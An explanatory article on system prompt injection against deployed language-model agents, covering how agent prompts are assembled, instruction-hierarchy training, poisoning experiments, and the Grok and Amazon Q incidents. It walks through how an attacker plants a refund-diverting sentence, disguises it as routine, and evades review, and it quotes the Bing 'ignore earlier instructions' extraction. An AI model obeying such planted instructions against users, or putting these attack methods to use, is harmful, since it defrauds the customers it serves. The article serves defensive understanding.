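# System prompt injection against deployed language-model agents

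## What system prompt injection is and how it differs from user-side injection

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands, sending email or issuing payments. The operator, the company or developer that deploys the agent, directs it through a system prompt. These instructions come before every conversation, and the model is trained to prioritize them over what users type. System prompt injection is an attack in which someone without the operator's authority gets text into the system prompt, or into other text that the agent gives the same priority. Some researchers call it system prompt poisoning.

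Plain prompt injection, the older and better-known attack, got its name in 2022 from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for data. In the original, user-side form (also called direct prompt injection), the attacker types hostile instructions into the chat to try to make the model follow them instead of the operator's. In 2023 researchers described an indirect form, in which the attacker puts the instructions in a web page, an email or other material that the agent reads while it works. Both forms use a channel that the operator has reason to distrust, whereas system prompt injection uses the channel that carries the operator's own instructions. This difference changes who gets hurt and for how long.

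### Messages and roles

A chat model's input is a list of messages, each labeled with the role of its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, distinguishes five roles. System messages come from OpenAI and developer messages from whoever built the application. User messages contain what the end user types, assistant messages contain the model's replies, and tool messages contain the output of programs the model has called. For an online shop's support agent, the developer message might contain the refund policy, the user message a complaint about a broken kettle, and the tool message the order record the agent looked up.

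The label "developer" is fairly recent. In the May 2024 version of the specification, OpenAI (2024) noted that the role was formerly called "system". Researchers and other companies still call the operator's text the "system prompt".

OpenAI trains its models to place the operator's instructions above the user's and to give tool output no authority of its own. *Our approach to the Model Spec* puts this ordering at the core of the Spec. The model cannot check a message's role, which is set by the application. A developer may send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that no model wrote. OpenAI adds that the model cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer. A piece of text therefore gets its authority from the role of the message it arrives in, regardless of who wrote it. If the shop's software copies a stranger's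 sentence into the developer message, then as far as the model can tell, the shop wrote it.

Before the model reads the messages, a small program called a chat template joins them into one continuous text, with special markers to show where each role's part begins and ends. Other software then cuts that text into tokens (words or pieces of words). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the program on the user's computer sends a structured list, and OpenAI's server decides how to turn that list into a prompt. Unlike a database, which can receive a command and its data through separate channels, a language model receives a single stream. Only its training leads it to give text between one pair of markers priority over text between another.

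### How software assembles an agent's prompt

A simple chatbot's system prompt can be a paragraph that one person wrote, but an agent's prompt usually has many authors, because software assembles it, often afresh for each run, from a stored template, instruction files, skills, tool descriptions and saved memory. The makers of Codex, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and OpenClaw (a personal agent available through chat services such as Telegram and Discord) have published how this works.

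The core of the system prompt is a stored template, which the vendor or the operator's own developers normally write. Codex reads it from a file that the user can name in the program's settings; otherwise it uses the text that ships with the program for each model. OpenClaw's documentation page *System prompt* describes a template that code renders for every run from fixed sections on topics such as tool use, safety and the working directory. Model-provider plugins can replace a few of those sections and add their own text. In the shop's case, the template might be a database row or a box in an administration panel, and anyone who can write to it can change the agent's instructions.

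An instruction file is a text file that the agent loads as standing instructions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes several layers of them, most of them named CLAUDE.md. An organisation's IT department can install one for every user of a machine, and each user can write a personal one. A project team shares another through version control, so anyone whose change the project accepts can edit it. A CLAUDE.md file can also import other files, which can import others in turn, to a depth of four. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's file tries to import something from outside the working directory. Anthropic says this protects against files that other people commit to a shared project. OpenClaw loads a set of files that includes AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for the agent's persona and boundaries, and USER.md for a profile of its user. An OpenClaw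 documentation page calls these files "user-editable", but small programs called hooks can also alter or replace them before they reach the prompt.

Skills are installable packages of instructions, often with code, written by their publishers. For each available skill, OpenClaw's system prompt includes only the name, description and file path, with an instruction to open the full file when a task calls for it. A publisher can therefore put a short description in the system prompt and a much longer text in a file that the system prompt directs the agent to read.

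A tool's maker also writes the description of what the tool does and how to call it. Many tools run on outside servers that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. In the prompt that OpenAI's server builds for Codex, the tool definitions come before the template, and Bolin points out that an outside server can change its list of tools during a conversation. The descriptions a user read at installation may therefore be different later. *Claude Code Prompt Anatomy* (2026) reports that a connected server can also add a block of instructions to Claude Code's system prompt, though this source is a personal blog post and is less authoritative than the vendors' own documents.

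The last component is persistent memory, which consists of notes that the agent saves and loads again in later sessions. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever comes first. OpenClaw puts its MEMORY.md file into the system prompt. Users can edit these notes, but the agent usually writes them, and what it writes depends on what it has read.

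The three products place these pieces differently. OpenClaw puts instruction files and memory inside the system prompt. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md "as a user message after the system prompt", and Anthropic does not guarantee strict compliance with it. Codex puts its own sandbox rules and any developer instructions from the user's settings under the developer role, and puts instructions it gathers from several other sources under the user role. When OpenClaw runs on top of Codex, it lets Codex load AGENTS.md in Codex's usual way and forwards the remaining files as configuration, so a file's route can depend on the underlying engine even within one product. An attacker who changes one line of an instruction file may therefore gain the operator's authority in one product but only the user's authority in another.

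A lower-ranked instruction can last as long as a higher-ranked one. Codex resends the whole conversation each time it calls the model, so the model sees the text at the front again at every step. When a conversation grows too long, agent software replaces it with a condensed version, which can omit an instruction that somebody only typed into the chat. Claude Code then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back. A hostile line in that file would return with it and would also be present in the next session.

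### The definition and its neighbours

"Authority" in the definition of system prompt injection means permission rather than access. An employee of the shop who can edit the template commits system prompt injection by adding a line without the review the company requires. A manager with permission to change the refund policy can do so through the same panel without committing injection.

The definition includes text that the agent treats as equal to the system prompt, because products vary so much in where they place their files. A workable test is whether the agent's software automatically loads the text as instructions before handling the user's request. An altered AGENTS.md file passes this test even if it arrives under the user role, though this is a borderline case. A document that the agent opens partway through a task does not pass, and hostile instructions in it count as indirect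 injection. Text that imitates a system message well enough for the model to mistake it for one also meets the definition, whether or not it passes this test.

*System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) uses a broader definition, which includes an attacker who writes a malicious system prompt from scratch and distributes an application built around it. This attacker is the operator, so the prompt doesn't replace anyone else's instructions, and the users are dealing with a dishonest service. "Injection" seems the wrong word for this unless an honest developer adopts the prompt without knowing what it contains.

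They also include what they call implicit system prompts, which are instructions that don't have a message of their own. For instance, an application may paste its instructions and the user's question into a single string. The role label then can't distinguish system prompt injection from user-side injection, so one has to check whether the hostile text is in the part that the application adds to every request.

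| | System prompt injection | User-side prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | An outsider or an unauthorised insider | The person typing in the chat | Anyone who can write the page, email or tool output that the agent reads |
| Where it lands | The system prompt, or text that the agent treats as equal to it | The user's message | Usually a tool message |
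| Who is affected | Everyone who uses the agent while the text stays in place | Mainly the operator, through the attacker's own conversation | The user or operator whose task led the agent to the material, and anyone else whose business that task touches |
| How long it lasts | Until someone finds and removes it | Until the conversation ends or the software condenses it away | Until the task ends, but it starts again whenever an agent reads the material |
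| What access the attacker needs | A way to write to one of the prompt's parts, directly or through a supplier | The chat window | A place to leave text where the agent will find it |

The entries describe typical cases, and the categories can overlap. According to *Claude Code Prompt Anatomy*, Claude Code puts tool results under the user role, so user-side and indirect injections can both arrive there. An attack can also change from one kind to another. If an agent reads a malicious email and copies its instruction into a memory file, the indirect injection becomes part of the agent's standing instructions.

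Jailbreaking, which is often discussed alongside system prompt injection, means getting a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. The person doing it is usually the user, who wants the forbidden output. System prompt injection can work without overcoming those refusals, because an injected instruction can look like ordinary business, such as paying refunds into a different account. Guo and Cai report that their poisoned prompts worked without any jailbreak technique.

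System prompt extraction means getting an agent to disclose its system prompt. In February 2023 a Stanford student did this through user-side injection, telling Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its earlier instructions, and it revealed its internal guidelines and its code name, "Sydney". Unlike system prompt injection, extraction doesn't change the prompt, so the next person to open Bing Chat got the same one. Extraction can still help an attacker prepare for system prompt injection by revealing the operator's wording, which the attacker can then imitate.

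### Two formal definitions and what they leave out

Guo and Cai put the contrast between user-side injection and poisoning into symbols. Let f stand for the process by which a given model turns a system prompt s and a user prompt x into an answer. User-side injection leaves s alone and changes one user prompt from x to x′, with the result that

f(s, x′) ≠ f(s, x).

Poisoning leaves the users' prompts alone and replaces s by s′. An attack counts as poisoning if there exist such an s′ and a non-empty set X of user prompts for which

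f(s′, x) ≠ f(s, x) for every x in X.

The notation captures the difference between altering the input to a single request, as in user-side injection, and altering the input that all requests share, as in poisoning. But the inequality is far too broad as a definition of poisoning, because Guo and Cai do not restrict how s′ comes about and require only that X be nonempty.

Suppose the shop's owner extends the refund period from 30 days to 60. Customers who ask about a purchase made between 31 and 60 days ago now get a different answer. The edited prompt is an s′, and these customers' questions form a set X on which the answers differ, so by the definition the owner has poisoned the shop's own agent. The user-side inequality has the same fault, because a customer who rephrases an honest question and gets a better answer also satisfies it.

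The set X constrains the definition less than it seems to. Guo and Cai have to exclude the empty set, since a claim about every member of an empty set is automatically true, but they allow a set with one member. If the two system prompts produce different answers to even a single question, X can contain just that question. The condition therefore requires only that some user prompt exists on which s and s′ give different answers. Guo and Cai address the effect on all later users, which is the reason to study the attack, only in a remark that a larger X makes the attack more general.

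Another difficulty is that f is not strictly a function. Language models normally sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same system prompt and question can produce different answers. The inequality can then hold even when s′ and s are identical. Comparing probability distributions over answers instead of single answers would solve this problem, but trivial edits could still satisfy the inequality, because even an extra blank line can shift the probabilities slightly.

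Guo and Cai's condition for an attack A to be a poisoning attack also contains a logical slip. It never mentions A and requires only that a suitable s′ and X exist. Taken literally, once one such prompt exists for a given model, any action counts as poisoning. They evidently mean s′ to be the prompt that the attacker actually installs.

Repairing the definition takes two additions, a lack of authorisation and an aim. Let G be the set of outcomes that the attacker wants, say refunds that go to the attacker's account, and let D be the mix of requests that ordinary users send. System prompt injection occurs when someone without authority over the operator's instructions causes s to become s′ in order to make outcomes in G more likely. How well it worked is then a separate quantity:

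Δ = Pr(outcome in G, given s′ and x drawn from D) − Pr(outcome in G, given s and x drawn from D).

Distinguishing an injection from a successful one is useful because a hostile line that the model always ignores is still an injection, with Δ equal to zero, but the original inequality would not count it as an attack. The inequality would also wrongly count some improvements as successful poisoning, such as Guo and Cai's result with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose score on mathematics problems rose from 21.2% to 26.0% under one of their poisoned prompts.

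However, no refinement of f will let the model determine whether an edit was authorised. That depends on who made the edit and whether they had permission, but the model receives only the text. The same string can be a legitimate edit by the shop's owner or an attack by an intruder.

### One hostile sentence in three places

Suppose the shop's own rules tell the support agent to check each refund request against the order record and to refund the card the customer used. An attacker writes one more sentence, saying that refunds no longer need a check and should go to an account the attacker names. The wording stays the same throughout, and only where the attacker puts it changes.

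First the attacker opens a chat as a customer and types the sentence into the message box. It reaches the model as a user message, below the shop's rules, and a well-trained model should refuse. If the model complies, the shop loses whatever the attacker can claim in that conversation. Other customers are unaffected because their conversations are separate lists of messages that don't contain the sentence. To repeat the attack, the attacker must open another chat and succeed again. Each attempt leaves the hostile sentence in a transcript, next to whatever account or address the attacker gave.

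Now the attacker emails the same sentence to the shop's support address. A staff member has asked the agent to work through 40 waiting emails, and the attacker's is the eleventh. The agent opens it with its mail tool, and the text comes back as tool output, which by default should carry no authority. If the agent obeys it anyway, the harm spreads beyond the attacker's own case, because the sentence stays in the conversation while the agent handles the remaining 29 emails, and any refunds it grants there may go to the attacker's account. The ten customers whose emails came earlier are safe. The effect stops when the batch is finished, provided that the agent has saved no note of the new "rule" and does not open the email again. The attacker could send many such emails, but each would work only if the agent read and obeyed it.

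In the last version, the attacker gets the sentence into the stored template, right after the shop's genuine refund rules. This requires more access than a chat window or an email address provides, and some ways of getting that access are much harder than others. Once in the template, the sentence has the same rank as the rules around it. Only the model maker's instructions rank higher, and they don't cover which account a shop should use for refunds. The model might still detect that the sentence contradicts the surrounding rules. OpenAI's models, for example, are supposed to disregard an instruction that seems to be a mistake. But a careful attacker would also edit the surrounding rules to remove the contradiction.

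Every customer who asks for a refund is now exposed. Suppose, using invented but modest figures, that the shop has 200 refund conversations a day and nobody notices the problem for five days. If the model followed the sentence in only one in ten of those 1,000 conversations, 100 refunds would go to the attacker. That is more than three times as many as the email could have diverted from other customers if the agent had always obeyed it. The shop would probably have to pay the affected customers a second time.

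None of the 100 customers typed anything unusual. They also could not have seen the sentence, since users normally see only the messages meant for them and may not know that a system prompt exists. When they complain, staff who read the transcripts will see polite requests and an agent confirming that the money is on its way.

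## How models treat hostile text in the system prompt

Whether the shop's agent would act on the attacker's sentence depends on how the model's maker trained it to settle conflicts between messages. OpenAI researchers described this training in papers from 2024 and 2026. In both papers, the training is meant to stop users and strangers from overriding the operator, and it relies on the system prompt coming from the operator. If an attacker has written part of the system prompt, the training leads the model to give the attacker's text the operator's priority.

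### How developers train the instruction hierarchy

Early chat models had message roles but did not reliably prioritize one over another. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared this to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. To fix it, they trained a model to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over text returned by tools.

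A model must still follow most lower-ranked instructions. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish, the bot should comply because the request fits the dealer's instructions. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. A customer who tells the bot to sell a car for a dollar, or to become a gardening helper, gives a misaligned instruction. The bot should ignore it, or refuse if it can't carry on otherwise.

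For aligned instructions, a language model wrote compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and broke them into parts. The researchers spread the parts over messages of different rank and trained the target model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. To get realistic attacks on web browsing, they rewarded another model for planting instructions in search results that diverted the target model from its task. They then trained the target model to give its original answer despite the planted instructions.

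They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version trained similarly but without the hierarchy examples. The hierarchy model did better on all the main tests, including a 63% improvement in resisting attempts to extract the system prompt. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. However, it refused some additional harmless requests that resembled attacks.

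Wallace and colleagues also tried writing the ranking into the system message as a rule, but training worked much better. Anyone who can edit the prompt can also delete the rule, which is another drawback for an operator worried about system prompt injection.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but later work keeps the principle. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to GPT-5-Mini. (This is Chuan Guo of OpenAI, not Jiawei Guo of the University at Buffalo, who is the Guo in Guo and Cai.) Their ranking has one more level than the 2024 version because it puts OpenAI's system messages above the operator's developer messages.

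Each exercise has a higher-ranked message containing an easy rule, a blank for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that checks whether the reply follows the rule. The rule might be to include the word "kiwi" or never to reveal a certain PIN. An attacker model without safety guardrails drafts the lower-ranked message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, sees whether the reply passed, and revises until it stops or runs out of attempts. GPT-5-Mini then answers the finished message several times and earns reward for the replies that pass. A model could score well by refusing everything that mentions a password, so the researchers added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

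Robustness here means the share of prompts on which the model keeps the higher-ranked rule despite a conflicting message. It rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average over 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against human testers who adapted their attacks to the model. On questions typical of ChatGPT use, GPT-5-Mini's win rate against the older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

In the post announcing this work, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), OpenAI describes the goal as getting models to prioritize "the most trusted instructions", but the model can still judge trust only by the message's role.

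### Why the same rule serves an attacker at the top

Guo and colleagues write the hierarchy as an operation on sets. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies. Let C₁, C₂, C₃ and C₄ be the sets of replies that satisfy the instructions in the system, developer, user and tool messages respectively. Going down the ranking, at each level i,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

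So a lower-ranked instruction narrows the choice of replies if it is compatible with everything above it, and drops out if it isn't.

Suppose OpenAI's system message doesn't mention refunds, so B₁ contains replies that send a refund to any account. The shop's genuine rules narrow this to B₂, the replies that refund the customer's own card. When the attacker types the hostile sentence into the chat, C₃ contains only replies that pay the attacker's account. No reply is in both B₂ and C₃, so the model ignores the sentence and refunds the customer's card.

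Now suppose the attacker replaces the shop's rule in the developer message with the hostile one. C₂ then contains only replies that pay the attacker. B₁ includes such replies, so B₂ consists of them. If a customer asks for a refund to their card, no reply in B₂ satisfies the request, so it drops out. The customer is now in the attacker's earlier position, making a demand that conflicts with the operator's message, and a model that follows the priority rule perfectly will ignore it.

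If the attacker adds the hostile sentence but leaves the genuine rule beside it, no reply can satisfy both, so C₂ is empty. Under the formula, the model should then discard the entire developer message, including the parts unrelated to refunds, which is presumably unintended. The formula covers conflicts between ranks but not conflicts within a single message, which the model has to resolve by guessing what the author meant.

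As in the formula, the adversarial text in IH-Challenge's training data goes only into lower-ranked messages. This is because the checking program needs a standard for correct replies before the attacker model writes anything, and it takes that standard from the higher-ranked message. A hostile instruction in that message would become part of the standard, and the model would be rewarded for obeying it. Wallace and colleagues stated the underlying assumption in 2024, writing that system messages "can only be provided by the application developer".

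One training example shows how a model's response to an instruction can depend on which message contains it. The system message sets up a bot that helps people find hobbies. The user message tells the bot to recommend the same absurd hobby to everyone and to insist that they first buy a rare and expensive piece of equipment from a particular retailer. The model learns to refuse. If the same text were in the system message, the model would judge user messages against it, and a request for a cheaper hobby would count as misaligned. It is hard to train a model to reject such text based on its content alone, because a real business could write a similar prompt.

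Better hierarchy training should make a successful system prompt injection more reliable. GPT-5-Mini followed the developer's message in 83% of test conflicts between developer and user before IH-Challenge training, and in 95% afterwards. The same improvement that helps an agent resist user attacks when the developer's message is honest would make it harder for users to talk the agent out of following a hostile one. This is an inference from a test of ordinary role conflicts, and a model might still resist a developer message whose purpose was plainly harmful.

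### What happened when researchers poisoned the prompt

Guo and Cai directly tested hostile text in the system prompt and measured harm by wrong answers. The second version of their paper covers GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash. The models worked on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks graded by running the code.

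Each of the four models received poisoned prompts in four settings. The system prompt was either explicit (in its own message) or implicit (in the same string as the user's question), and the model either answered in single calls or worked through a long conversation. This gives 16 combinations of model and setting for each set of tasks.

In every combination they tried three poisoning strategies. The simplest adds a plain instruction that runs contrary to the task. The other two rely on misleading examples in the prompt, and one of these adds worked reasoning to the examples. With an explicit prompt and single calls, the plain instruction had these effects on the mathematics problems:

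| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 466 of 500 (93.2%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 99% |
| GPT-5-mini | 457 of 500 (91.4%) | 15 of 500 (3.0%) | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 382 of 500 (76.4%) | 187 of 500 (37.4%) | 51% |

The last column divides the drop in score by the original score, so that strong and weak models can be compared fairly. By this measure, Gemini-2.5-flash lost nearly all of its original score. It must have followed the hostile instruction almost every time, because if the instruction had only confused it, it would still have solved many of the easier problems.

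GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, held up better. GPT-4o-mini kept about half of its correct answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose in one condition by 24 problems out of 500. That rise may be noise, since it is slightly under two standard errors if one treats the two runs as independent samples. But GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't collapse in that condition as the newer models in the table did.

A likely explanation is that the newer models follow instructions more faithfully, including hostile ones. If so, the older models seem robust only because they follow instructions less faithfully, which would also make them worse at following an honest operator's instructions. A comparison of four models from two companies can't settle this, because the models differ in many other ways.

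#### The plain instruction did the most damage

In Guo and Cai's results table, the plain instruction produced the lowest HumanEval score in all 16 combinations of model and setting, and the lowest MATH score in 13 of 16. The HumanEval results contradict the claim in their discussion that the example-based strategies had an advantage on that benchmark.

The plain instruction was also much faster to prepare, taking about 2 seconds compared with about 5 minutes for the example-based poison. Either is quick enough for an attacker who has already gained access to the prompt, but the difference matters to one who has only a moment at an open administration panel.

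False worked examples may be harder to notice than hostile instructions, an advantage that accuracy scores can't measure. Anyone who reads through the shop's template will notice a sentence telling the agent to give wrong answers, but they would have to check the working to notice a false example. An attacker who expects someone to review the prompt might accept a smaller effect for a better chance of going unnoticed.

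#### Long conversations and reminders

Guo and Cai also ran conversations of 500 turns and found that the hostile text remained effective throughout. One reason is that the application resends the system prompt with every call. The model's earlier answers may also reinforce the effect, because models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, and after a hundred turns the transcript contains a hundred replies that follow the hostile text. Either would explain the persistence, but if the transcript carries the effect, open conversations may continue to go wrong after an operator removes the hostile text.

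They then tested a defence called Explicit Reminder, which repeats the original task in each user message, but it failed. The set rule above predicts this for an explicit prompt, because the reminder arrives under the user role and conflicts with the higher-ranked system message. A well-trained model ignores the reminder for the same reason that it ignores a customer's attempt to rewrite the refund policy. With an implicit prompt, the model has no difference in rank to apply, so the failure there would need another explanation.

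Moving the reminder into the system prompt would solve the problem of rank, but the attacker could then edit the reminder. A check that the stored prompt still matches the approved one avoids this because it runs outside the model.

### From wrong answers to harmful actions

These results show that a system prompt can make a capable model fail at a task it would otherwise do well, but not that it can make the model do something harmful with tools. There are reasons why a model might do the first without the second.

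An instruction to get mathematics wrong is strange but harmless in itself. A teacher might want flawed solutions for a class to correct, or a quiz writer might need plausible wrong answers. Operators want models that follow odd instructions without asking for an explanation, and Gemini-2.5-flash's score of 0.8% partly reflects that behavior. A model that refused such an instruction would be safer against Guo and Cai's attack but less useful to operators with legitimate reasons for giving it.

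A model might hesitate to send a customer's refund to a stranger because doing so harms the customer, even if it wouldn't hesitate to give a wrong answer. But an attacker can write the instruction so that the harm isn't apparent. If the prompt describes the attacker's account as the shop's new refund processor, the payment looks routine to the model. Guo and Cai's percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how many refunds the shop would lose, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

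Their attack is also broader than most real attackers would want. If an agent gives wrong answers 99% of the time, users will soon notice. The attacker in the shop example needs the agent to behave normally except when it pays a refund. Pham and Le (2026) study this kind of conditional poisoning in *PARASITE*. Accuracy over a whole benchmark is a poor measure of such an attack, since a prompt that misdirects one refund in fifty would barely change the average.

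### What the operator's message cannot unlock

An attacker who takes over the operator's authority is bound by the same limits as the operator. OpenAI divides the rules in its Model Spec into hard rules and defaults. Hard rules are mostly prohibitions, and neither developers nor users can override them. Defaults are meant to be helpful in most cases, and developers or users can change them. A hard rule prohibits helping someone make a bomb, so the model should refuse that request even if it comes from the operator. The policy against abusive language is a default, so a user can ask the model for a roast.

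An attacker who writes in the developer message can thus change the agent's defaults for every conversation but should gain nothing against the hard rules. This protection helps most when the attacker wants dangerous information, because the model can often recognize the danger from the request. It helps much less in the shop, where whether a refund is theft depends on who owns the receiving account, which the prompt doesn't include.

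OpenAI's Model Spec lists deception by a third party, for example through malicious instructions hidden in a website, as one way a model might come to pursue the wrong objective. It recommends that the model follow the chain of command carefully. This is sound advice when the third party's text is on a web page, because web content ranks lowest in the chain. But when the text is in the developer message, following the chain of command means obeying the third party.

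Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, an operator may restrict or adjust what Claude does for users, but may not turn it against those users' basic interests. In principle, this rules out diverting the refunds, whether the instruction comes from an intruder or a dishonest shop. But the rule helps only if Claude recognizes what the instruction does, which an attacker can try to hide by describing the account as a refund processor.

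### How well the limits hold

Models don't always follow the limits their makers publish. Guo and colleagues included a test in which the developer message conflicts with the system message, which ranks above it. An attacker who has taken over the operator's message and is trying to override OpenAI's would create this kind of conflict. GPT-5-Mini followed the system message in 86% of these conflicts both before and after the IH-Challenge training, whereas in conflicts between system and user messages the figure rose from 84% to 95%.

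The remaining 14% doesn't measure how often a hostile operator could get help with a bomb, because OpenAI also trains its hard rules directly into the model. Those rules don't depend on a system message to state them. But a restriction that exists only in OpenAI's system message would be exposed to this kind of failure.

A restriction that exists only in the operator's prompt is even more exposed. In one of the best results in *IH-Challenge*, training reduced GPT-5-Mini's rate of unsafe replies from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt contained a safety policy, and the model remained helpful. The improvement comes from following the written policy more faithfully. An intruder who can edit the template containing the policy can therefore remove this protection by deleting the policy, without having to persuade the model to ignore it.

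An older result seems at first to show the opposite. Wallace and colleagues tested their model on two collections of jailbreaks and, according to the paper's appendix, placed them in the system message. After hierarchy training, the model's robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, with GPT-4 judging whether the model had refused. It rose even though the training included no jailbreaks and taught the model to rank system messages highest, which one might expect to make it comply more often.

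The same model also refused harmless requests more often when they were written in the style of a jailbreak, which suggests it had learned to distrust that style wherever it appeared. This helps against an attacker who pastes a well-known jailbreak into the template. It wouldn't help much against a sentence about refund accounts, because that sentence reads like the rest of the shop's instructions.

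None of the hostile prompts described so far went to an agent that could move money or send email. The *IH-Challenge* tests do include one with agents, and GPT-5-Mini got the maximum score on it after training. In the example Guo and colleagues show from that test, the hostile instruction is in a tool's output, which has the lowest rank in the hierarchy and is where the model has been taught to expect such instructions. The refund sentence in the developer message would rank two levels higher.

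## Changes to the stored prompt by intruders and insiders

To get the refund sentence into the developer message, an attacker has to change something the shop's software reads when it builds that message. The most direct target is the stored template. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe hostile or unapproved text in the prompts of some well-known products, but they differ widely in who was responsible and how much of each account is credible.

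### Where operators keep the prompt and who can edit it

An operator can write the prompt into the program's source code, which developers keep in a repository, a shared store that records every version of each file. A colleague usually reviews a change before it goes in, and the new wording reaches users when the company next releases the program.

That is slow for a prompt that may need changes several times a week. An operator can instead keep the prompt in a configuration service, which holds settings that running programs fetch over the network, or in a database, often edited through an administration panel. Either would let the shop's support manager correct the refund policy in an afternoon without an engineer.

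Who can tamper with the prompt also depends on where it is stored. If it is in the source code, an attacker has to get a change into the repository, either as someone with the right to make changes or through an automated build system that holds a key. If it is in a database, anyone with an account on the panel, the database's administrators and the application itself may be able to change it. The application often uses a single account for all its database work. The shop's application has to save chat messages, so its account has write access, which includes the prompts unless someone has restricted the account table by table. A flaw in any part of the application that uses the database may then be enough to let an attacker change the agent's instructions.

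An edit to the stored template takes effect without a new deployment. The shop's software reads the template from the database for each request, or every few minutes if it keeps a copy in memory, and every conversation that starts after the next read uses the new text. Conversations already open also change if the software rebuilds the prompt for each call, but they keep the old wording if it saved the prompt when they began. In both cases, the edit leaves the program's own files unchanged.

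### Grok: two insiders' edits and a mistake

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that also replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025 the company had to explain unwanted text in Grok's prompt on three occasions.

In February, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had made the change, believing it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). In a post quoted by Windows Central, he added that xAI deliberately leaves its prompts open to users and reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out.

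Babuschkin didn't mention any rule that the employee had broken, and he said the system was "working as it should". If xAI required review of prompt changes at the time, the edit was system prompt injection, even though the employee meant well. Otherwise, it was a bad edit by someone with permission to make it. Either way, one person could evidently add a politically sensitive instruction to the prompt used for every user without anyone else reviewing it.

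The May case is clearer. On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. VentureBeat reported that someone who asked why business software is hard to replace might get a message about attacks on white farmers. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the X reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's code review process for prompt changes.

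xAI didn't publish the wording or name the person. Newsday (2025) attributed the edit to an xAI employee, and the company's promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review points the same way. Grok itself told a user that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but this adds nothing, because a model can't tell who edited its prompt.

The statement gives a start time but no end time. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the remarks stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of the replies, while xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The company then promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub, add checks on prompt changes, and have staff watch Grok's answers around the clock.

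The edit was easy to notice because it affected so many conversations unrelated to South Africa. If Grok had given the scripted response only to people who asked about the country, each reply would have looked like an ordinary, if slanted, answer, and users might have taken much longer to suspect the prompt.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. This time xAI blamed its own update to an "upstream code path", made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, according to posts quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. KION reported that the update was active for 16 hours and that xAI blamed instructions telling Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI froze Grok's account on X, removed the old code and restructured the system.

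From what xAI has said, the July case was an operator's mistake rather than an unauthorized change. It still shows that text can reach the prompt in a way that an inspection of the stored template could miss. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, searched for one of the blamed sentences in the history of the prompts xAI had been publishing since May and didn't find it. He attributed its absence to xAI's manual process for updating the public copy. An intruder who could alter the code that assembles the prompt could likewise add text that people relying on the published version wouldn't see.

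### Amazon Q: a hostile prompt in a software release

The July 2025 attack on Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, came from outside the company. The assistant is available as an extension to VS Code, a widely used code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reported that the extension had been installed more than 964,000 times since its publication, though this figure doesn't show how many people had the affected version.

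Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, keeps the extension's source code in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change through a pull request. At the time, an AWS service, CodeBuild, automatically built proposed changes, which involved running the submitter's code. According to an AWS (2025) bulletin, the attacker used this weakness to copy the build environment's memory, which included CodeBuild's access token for the repository.

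That token should have had narrower permissions. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token let the attacker commit code directly to the repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the attack through public commit records. On July 13 the attacker added the hostile prompt to a file that the extension did not yet use. A change to the packaging script twenty minutes later made it fetch that file and replace one of the extension's source files with it. The script did this only when building the public version, so Amazon's tests would have run on clean code. AWS released the compromised version on July 17.

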